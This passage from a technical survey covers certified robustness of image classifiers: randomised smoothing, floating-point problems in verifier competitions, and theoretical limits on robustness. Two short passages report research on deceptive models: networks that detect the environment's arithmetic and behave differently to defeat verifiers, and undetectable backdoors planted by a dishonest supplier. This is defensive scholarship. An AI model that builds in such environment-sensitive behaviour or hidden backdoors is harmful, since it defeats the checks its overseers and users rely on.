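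Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change a result. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. The 2025 organisers found that some counterexamples violated a requirement on one machine but not on another.

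The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one that required a counterexample to violate the property exactly and one that allowed a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox. SobolBox estimates a network's range from samples, so its "proofs" were never sound. On CIFAR-100, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 problems and came first under the exact rule. α,β-CROWN had reported counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 problems had both a claimed proof and a claimed counterexample. With the tolerance, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its score on that benchmark fell from 100 to zero.

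In 2026 the organisers decided that a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but does not count against another tool's proof. This prevents rounding errors from invalidating a correct proof, but two contradictory answers can still both earn points.

Rounding also weakens correct proofs, because most verifiers bound the output that a network would have in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this difference by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in different environments. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks. A network can use a sum like the one above as its switch, since the sum equals 0 in one order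 and 1 in another.

These networks were built to deceive, so the result does not show how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary network. When the proven margin is much larger than any plausible rounding error, the risk is probably small. The risk is more serious when a buyer receives both the network and its proof from a supplier with a reason to cheat. Szász and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the deployed network must cover every order in which its operations could run, which makes verification much harder.

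The competition's organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks would expose bugs in a verifier, but they would cover the deployed network only if the proofs also accounted for rounding in the network's arithmetic.

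## Guarantees from random noise

The verifiers in the last section work through a network unit by unit, which limits them to fairly small networks. Randomised smoothing has no such limit, because it needs only the network's answers. It takes any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and builds a new one from it:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

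To approximate the smoothed classifier $g$, a program makes many copies of an image and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. It then runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. If an attacker moves the image by much less than $\sigma$, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much.

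*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces the idea to differential privacy, where noise ensures that changing one record in a database barely affects the published results. Here the image corresponds to the database. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues used this link to train the first ImageNet classifier with provable robustness, but their formula understated how robust it was. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the exact radius.

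### The theorem and its proof

Suppose $f$ assigns noisy copies of $x$ to class A with probability at least $p_A$, and to each other class with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A \ge p_B$. Then $g$ returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 in 99% of draws.

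With two classes, the proof takes five steps:

1. Fix a change $\delta$. All we know about $f$ is that the region where it answers A contains a share of at least $p_A$ of the cloud around $x$. We want the smallest share of the shifted cloud, centred on $x + \delta$, that this region could contain.
2. At any point, divide the density of the shifted cloud by the density of the original one. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it grows with that distance.
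3. The worst region therefore contains every point up to some distance in that direction and none beyond it, so its boundary is a flat wall at right angles to $\delta$. Exchanging any part of this region for an equally probable part beyond the wall would increase its share of the shifted cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two distributions.
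4. Measured along $\delta$, the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the region to contain a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the wall must stand at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$.
5. The shifted cloud is closer to the wall by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, so the region contains a share $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$ of it. This is more than half, and A still wins, as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

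With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a second boundary for the runner-up class, and $R$ is the shift at which the two classes have equal shares.

The worst case in step 3 is a classifier that could exist, so $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For a linear classifier with two classes, $R$ equals the distance to the decision boundary. A neural network may be robust well beyond $R$.

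*Lipschitz Thinking* describes a second proof, which connects smoothing with the networks of known sensitivity in the last section. If each class's score is $\Phi^{-1}$ of its probability, no score changes faster than $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, and the margin rule for those networks then gives $R$. This limit depends only on the noise, so the base classifier can be anything. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026), for example, smooths the weighted vote of several networks.

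### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate, A.
2. Run $f$ on $n$ = 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for A. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count, because those copies selected the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, which is the probability at which a count this high or higher would occur with a chance of only $\alpha$ = 0.001.
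4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The algorithm sets $p_B = 1 - p_A$ because all the remaining votes could go to a single rival. The formula then simplifies to $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

If $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the answer "cat", the lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.99 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps.

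The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, and the radius is about 1.9. No image can have a larger radius with these settings, even if $f$ gives the same answer everywhere. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 2.2.

Setting $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$ is simple but can discard useful information. If A gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29, yet the algorithm abstains because A has less than half. Using the full formula requires a bound on every rival, and the standard correction divides $\alpha$ among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The method in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) typically reduces the effective number of classes to between three and five, without extra computation.

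### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network may still misclassify a slightly altered image, so a user who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base network has no guarantee.

A deployed system also has to approximate the vote. Cohen and colleagues run a smaller number of copies, return the leading class if its lead over the runner-up passes a significance test, and abstain otherwise. The chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's answer is at most $\alpha$. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. These abstention rates are for ordinary images. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer, but may make the system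 abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie. The guarantee is therefore much less useful where abstaining does as much harm as a wrong answer.

Each certificate also has a failure probability, usually 0.1%. *LipNeXt*, which presents a deterministic method, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower failure rate would require many more noisy copies. The claim about copies is overstated. In the "cat" example, lowering $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million, with the same 100,000 copies, reduces the radius only from 1.16 to 1.15. Whether the failure probability makes smoothing unsuitable depends on the application, and deterministic proofs are not absolute in practice either, since most ignore rounding.

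### Denoising before classifying

A large radius requires a base classifier that recognises noisy images, and networks trained on clean photographs do this badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the alternative of putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treating the pair as the base classifier. The theorem still applies because it holds for any $f$. A poor denoiser lowers $p_A$ and shrinks the radius but cannot make a certificate false.

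In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used diffusion models as ready-made denoisers, since these image generators learn to remove Gaussian noise. At step $t$ of its schedule, a diffusion model takes as input an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ plus noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is now a constant of the schedule. The program picks the step at which $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$, multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and denoises it in a single pass. Generating an image usually takes hundreds of passes, but here one pass was faster and gave higher accuracy. The researchers suggest that each further pass adds a little new noise and so destroys information about the original.

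The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at several ℓ2 radii, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | ImageNet 0.5 | ImageNet 1.0 | ImageNet 2.0 | ImageNet 3.0 | CIFAR-10 0.25 | CIFAR-10 0.5 | CIFAR-10 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 61 | 43 | 22 |
| Best without a denoiser, to 2022 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 | 74.9 | 63.4 | 39.8 |
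| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 |

In their ImageNet experiments, Carlini and colleagues used existing models without further training, but they fine-tuned the classifier for CIFAR-10. Their method's advantage disappeared at large radii. Under heavy noise, a denoiser may "hallucinate", turning the picture into a convincing image of another class. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, fine-tuned the classifier only on denoised images that still showed the right class. This raised ImageNet accuracy at radius 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4% while updating only 1% of the classifier's parameters.

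The last row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). They combined smoothing with adversarial training: they searched for noise that the denoiser removes badly, then fine-tuned the classifier on the results. Their ImageNet figures are the highest among the papers discussed here, but they come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four to five percentage points. On CIFAR-10 they used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues, which may explain their lower figures at small radii.

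For ℓ2 changes, smoothing does much better than the deterministic methods in the last section. The best of those methods reached 49.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), while smoothing reached 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. Part of the gap is due to extra data, because Carlini and colleagues used a classifier already trained on millions of other images.

### Choosing the noise level

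Since the radius is proportional to $\sigma$, more noise allows larger certificates but also hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a ready-made denoiser and classifier. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, and the radius 0 column gives accuracy on unaltered images.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
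|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.25$ | 86.61 | 57.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 73.49 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 1.0$ | 47.98 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 |

The zeros result from the sampling limit. With the 10,000 copies used here, no radius can exceed about $3.2\sigma$, which is 0.8 for the first row and 1.6 for the second.

Different images tolerate different amounts of noise, but the theorem assumes the same $\sigma$ at every point in the certified region. If $\sigma$ is chosen separately for each image, an attacker's change to the image might alter the choice. Sun and colleagues therefore choose $\sigma$ with a second smoothed classifier and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the failure probabilities add up. After fine-tuning, this model reached 45.27% at radius 0.5 and 6.65% at radius 2.0. A fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5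 is still better at small radii, but the new method lets one model cover the whole range. Certification takes about 60% longer.

### The cost in model calls

Certifying one image usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the base classifier, while a prediction without a certificate can use as few as 100. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph. At that rate, the standard set of 50,000 test images takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor (*RRISE*, 2026). Adding a diffusion model makes each run slower. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies a second, so 100,000 copies would take about two minutes.

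The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer copies, but this shrinks the radius. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is about 1.0 if 991 of 1,000 copies agree, compared with 1.16 if the same share of 100,000 agree. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how the radius depends on the number of copies and extends smoothing to models that take both images and text.

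*RRISE* replaces the sampling with a network trained to predict the vote shares directly, then uses conformal calibration to turn its predictions into radii. The conformal guarantee holds only on average across images, whereas Cohen's method has a failure probability of at most 0.1% on any particular image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) treats most of the network as linear near the image, calculates an approximate distribution of its outputs and samples from that instead. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. However, the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, so the certificate also depends on the quality of the approximation. A linear approximation is most accurate for small noise, but noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by a typical ℓ2 distance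 of 14, far more than any certified radius.

### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink

An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ changes. If an image has $d$ numbers and each changes by at most $r$, the straight-line length of the change is at most $r\sqrt{d}$, so an ℓ2 radius $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of $R/\sqrt{d}$. The example's ℓ2 radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 5.3 brightness steps on a CIFAR-10 image, but only about three-quarters of a step on an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 numbers.

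Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that when the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixel values, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Their proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of the pixel values. As with the linear classifiers discussed earlier, noise moves the sum by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and an attacker can move it by $rd$, so the attacker matches the noise once $r$ reaches $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. The limit applies to any certificate based only on vote shares, because vote shares cannot rule out this classifier. A method that uses more information about the network might avoid the limit.

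A larger $\sigma$ can partly compensate. Cohen and colleagues note that high-resolution images stay recognisable under more noise, because the noise averages out over neighbouring pixels. If an image becomes four times as wide and four times as high, $\sqrt{d}$ grows by a factor of four, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same if $\sigma$ can also grow by that factor.

In practice, smoothing is competitive only for small ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.43. The model with 65.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore has at least 65.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, almost the same as the best deterministic result, 66.04%. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned model has 8.83% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, far below the best deterministic result, 40.39%.

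### Text and other discrete inputs

Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, so researchers randomly mask, substitute or delete words instead. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed masking all but a few randomly chosen parts of the input before each vote, and Jiehang Zeng and colleagues applied masking to text in 2021.

The proof is simpler than for Gaussian noise. Suppose a review has 100 words, each vote uses ten of them, and an attacker replaces three words. The probability that none of the three is among the ten visible words is

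$$\frac{90 \cdot 89 \cdot 88}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98} \approx 0.727.$$

In those cases the model receives the same input as before the attack, so the attack can change at most 27.3% of the votes. A class that had at least 80% of the votes before the attack keeps at least 52.7% and still wins. Four replacements could change 34.8% of the votes, so the certificate covers only three.

This certificate covers replacing any three words, in any positions, with any other words. It does not cover inserting or deleting a word, which changes the length of the text and moves the words that follow. Three replacements can reverse the meaning of a review, in which case the guaranteed answer is wrong. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of their test news articles against changes to any five words, and more than half of their short film reviews against changes to any two.

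In 2020, Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu used random synonyms instead. Their certificate covers swapping words for synonyms from a fixed table, but not misspellings or words outside the table.

Random deletion can give a guarantee against insertions, deletions and substitutions together. Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues applied it to a malware detector in 2023 and reported 91% certified accuracy against any 128 such edits to a file's bytes. If each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion, all traces of 128 edits disappear with probability $0.995^{128}$, or about 53%. The edits can therefore change at most 47% of the votes, so the detector needs more than 97% of the votes to certify its result against that many edits.

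## What limits worst-case robustness in principle

The defences described so far all leave a gap between accuracy on unaltered inputs and worst-case accuracy. Better methods might close it, unless the task itself makes that impossible. Theorists have looked for such limits in the data distribution, the number of training examples, the size of the model, the geometry of high-dimensional space and the amount of computation required. They have proved theorems in all these areas, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the theorems' assumptions hold for real data.

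### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $3y/\sqrt d$ and variance 1. With $d = 10{,}000$, this mean is only $\pm 0.03$, so a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss.

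The average of the weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to $6/\sqrt d$, or 0.06 in the example, can move all the weak features against the label. This shifts the mean of their average to three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.1%.

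No classifier can avoid this. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution of the opposite class. An attacked input whose strong feature is right therefore looks the same as an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, but the two need opposite answers. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the second 5% of ordinary ones, so each percentage point of ordinary accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum accuracy under attack by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More data would not help, because the limit also applies to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

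Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that the classes in common image collections do not overlap like this. If all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can choose the class of the nearest possible image, and no change smaller than $r$ will alter its answer. For the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031, the classes must be at least 0.062 apart, and the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm.

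This measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because samples from different classes can be far apart even when the classes themselves are not. In 10,000 samples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature. That is far above the 0.12 that the argument requires, yet no very accurate classifier is robust on this task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole classes while their measurements concern samples.

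Bartoldson and colleagues' comparison of models with human raters provides better evidence. It suggests that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable at this radius, but much less than the best models show.

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods instead. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 44% of attacked test images. Overlapping classes would not explain such a large gap. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for a network trained with TRADES from 43 to 26 percentage points and raised its accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%.

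### How much data robustness takes

In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described a task in which robustness requires many more examples than accuracy. Each of $d$ features is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label, plus independent noise whose standard deviation grows as $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but the number needed to train a robust one grows roughly as $\sqrt d$.

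Suppose there are 10,000 features and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner can multiply its single example by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On new inputs, the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right 99.99% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.5 can lower the margin by half the sum of the absolute weights, by the dual-norm identity. The weights are mostly noise, so this reduction is about 20,000 and the classifier almost always fails. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise, so the attack lowers the margin by only about 7,500 and robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

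Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, but only for this kind of distribution. Statistical learning theory instead gives a number of examples that is enough for any distribution. This number depends on the VC dimension $v$ of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with $d$ features and a constant term, $v = d+1$.

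In ordinary learning, a learner can pick whichever classifier in a given class best fits the training data. The robust version, which adversarial training approximates, picks the classifier with the fewest errors when each training example may undergo its worst allowed change. In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that this can fail. For one class of VC dimension 1, no learner restricted to classifiers in the class succeeds, however much data it has. They also proved that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable if the learner may combine several classifiers from the class in a vote. The number of examples in their guarantee could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

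Two papers from 2026 remove the exponential growth. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, instead train a separate classifier on each subset of the examples. Voting helps because different classifiers fail on different perturbations. If three classifiers each misread a different altered version of an image, none is robust, but their majority vote is right on every version.

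When the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is short:

1. Leave out each training example in turn, and let $q$ be the number of examples that the remaining vote gets wrong under some allowed change. Fix one such change for each.
2. At least half of the classifiers trained without a given one of these examples err on its fixed change. Classifiers trained with it never do.
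3. By averaging, at least a sixteenth of all subsets produce classifiers that err on at least $q/5$ of the fixed changes.
4. A classifier can make a particular set of $q/5$ errors only if its subset omits all those examples, which is true of at most a share $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets.
5. A class of VC dimension $v$ can produce only about $(eq/v)^v$ different sets of errors. These facts are compatible only if $q \le 60v$.

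With $v = 10$ and 60,000 examples, at most 600 fail, so the expected robust error is at most about 1%. For every perturbation set, the number of examples needed has the same order as in ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove a matching result for classes that contain no perfectly robust classifier.

This is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. A guarantee for every distribution must cover the hardest one, and learning that one with linear classifiers on 10,000 features takes at least thousands of examples, with or without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues studied a task so easy that ordinary learning needs only one example, and robustness removes part of that advantage. The VC result is also of little use for deep networks, because their VC dimension usually exceeds the number of training images. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained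 networks would reduce robust overfitting.

### Model size

A model may need far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured a precise trade-off for networks with one hidden layer. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a general version. Leaving out logarithms and constants, it is

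$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input values and $p$ the number of parameters. The inputs have a typical length of about 1 and the labels contain random noise. The model's mean squared training error falls below the noise level by $\varepsilon$. Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded therefore requires on the order of $nd$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, $nd$ is about 154 million, whereas about 50,000 parameters can be enough to fit the labels.

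The proof compares the number of available functions with the chance that a given one fits the noise. It assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ typically varies by only about $L/\sqrt d$ over random inputs. A fixed function then matches the noise in $n$ labels with probability at most about $e^{-n\varepsilon^2 d/L^2}$. With $p$ bounded parameters, the class contains roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the noise, $p$ must be at least about $n\varepsilon^2 d/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

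*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture for two-layer ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor, without bounding the weights. A bound is needed for three-layer networks, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed examples with huge weights that violate the law.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more extreme inputs. The law keeps its original form only if the number of parameters $p$, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most 61 times the number of training examples $n$. The original law requires on the order of $nd$ parameters for a smooth fit, where $d$ is the input dimension, and $nd$ exceeds that limit whenever $d$ is above 61. For larger models Peter proves a weaker bound, which requires only on the order of $n\sqrt d$ parameters.

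The law of robustness is less closely tied to adversarial robustness than its name implies, because the Lipschitz constant it bounds measures a model's steepest slope anywhere, including far from any real input. Bubeck calls the law's interpretation "fairly speculative" and the steepest slope a convenient proxy for robustness. The law also applies only to models that fit label noise, which early stopping can prevent.

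A large, smooth model may still not be useful. Shmalo constructs a network with $2n$ neurons that fits any labels on $n$ well-separated training points, with a Lipschitz constant below 5. The network's function has a small bump at each training point, with height equal to that point's label. Its output is zero for a typical new input, so it memorises the training data without generalising.

### Geometry

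Isoperimetry also explains why most points on the earlier 500-dimensional sphere lie close to an error even when errors cover only 1% of the surface. Of all regions with a given area, a round cap gains the least area when it expands by a fixed distance. The edge of a 1% cap is about $2.33/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.10$ from the equator, so expanding the cap by 0.10 makes it cover half the sphere, and expanding it by another 0.10 makes it cover 99%. Any other error region that covers 1% of the surface gains at least as much area, whatever classifier produced it.

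In 2018 Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images, treated as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class. A random image from that class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class. For a class spread evenly over half the cube, $U = 2$, and at a distance of 1 the probability is at least 98.6%. As *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out, the argument needs this density to stay bounded as the dimension grows.

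Real images easily break that condition. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image covered only half its range, $U$ would be $2^{3072}$. The formula would then guarantee nothing at distances below about 26, although two random images from such a class are typically only 11 apart. Real images are even more restricted, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. This restriction also weakens the law of robustness, because a smaller effective dimension replaces $d$ if images vary in only a few independent ways.

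### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, finding it may take too much computation. Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn gave an example in 2018, and a simple version uses cryptography. Suppose the first number in each input is 0.01 times the label, and the rest are $+1$ or $-1$. For one class, a secret key determines the second half of these values from the first half. For the other, the second half is random.

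A classifier that reads only the first number is perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who may change each number by 0.1 can reverse that number's sign. Rounding restores the other values, so anyone with the key can classify the inputs robustly with almost no errors. If the encryption is secure, no practical learner can do so from examples alone. The construction rules out an efficient method that works for every task, but there is no reason to think that distinguishing pictures of cats from pictures of dogs depends on a secret key.

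Voting can also take a lot of computation. Montasser proves that for some classes of VC dimension $v$, a learner that relies on a robust training routine must run it at least $2^{v+1}-1$ times, regardless of how much data it has. With $v = 10$, that is 2,047 runs. For linear classifiers, a number of runs proportional to the VC dimension is enough. Each run must also solve the inner maximisation exactly, which is usually intractable for neural networks.

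AI systems have not settled these questions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of results found by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes several major hardness proofs but none about robust learning. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) asks whether some classes of robust functions can be learned efficiently only through non-robust classifiers.

Computational limits also restrict what the recipient of a classifier can check. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor and then control the classifier's output through tiny changes to its input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the altered classifier from an honest one.

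## Whether the perturbation set matches real failures

Most of the defences and limits described so far concern small norm balls. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that these are usually the wrong perturbation sets for studying security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would be limited to changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing example.

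### What attackers can do

Real attackers usually have more freedom than the perturbation set allows. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or add a wide border to get past an automated copyright filter, because viewers will put up with either. A spammer can write a message from scratch, as long as it delivers the advertisement. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

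Norm balls also correspond poorly to what people notice. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but some pixels along its edges turn from black to white. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball around the original image needs a radius close to 1 to include the shifted image, so it also includes almost every other possible image.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had yet broken inside its ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, accuracy fell to 0% although the digits stayed readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused a misclassification, typically within six tries.

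An attacker can even submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier, because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was 7.9 points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images and 42.3 points more accurate under PGD. If all errors are equally bad, the adversarially trained network is the better choice only when attacks make up more than 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%, of its inputs.

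Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, took a partly different view in the paper. He held that for security the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A one-step gradient attack reliably finds errors in most undefended models, even though the inputs it produces are a negligible share of all possible inputs.

### The norm ball as a minimum requirement

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends robustness within norm balls as a minimum requirement. It argues that if a meaningless change to an image alters a model's answer, the model must be relying on something irrelevant to the class, which is a flaw even if no attacker would exploit it.

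*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) argues that if no change within the perturbation ball alters the true class, a single failure inside it is enough to show that the model is not robust. Passing the test does not prove robustness, because a model that passes may still fail just outside the ball.

A norm ball also has an exact definition, which a proof needs. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can define "images with the same meaning" precisely enough to certify a model against all of them. A second network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. A norm-ball certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't need a second network.

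This is a good defence of norm balls as a quality test, but the security objection still stands, because an attacker who can use perturbations outside the ball will. The defence also holds only if the true class is the same throughout the ball.

### Changes that alter the true class

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that the assumption that all images inside the perturbation ball share the same true class fails for handwritten digits at commonly used radii. The researchers looked for changes inside the ball that alter the true class but not the model's answer, the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example.

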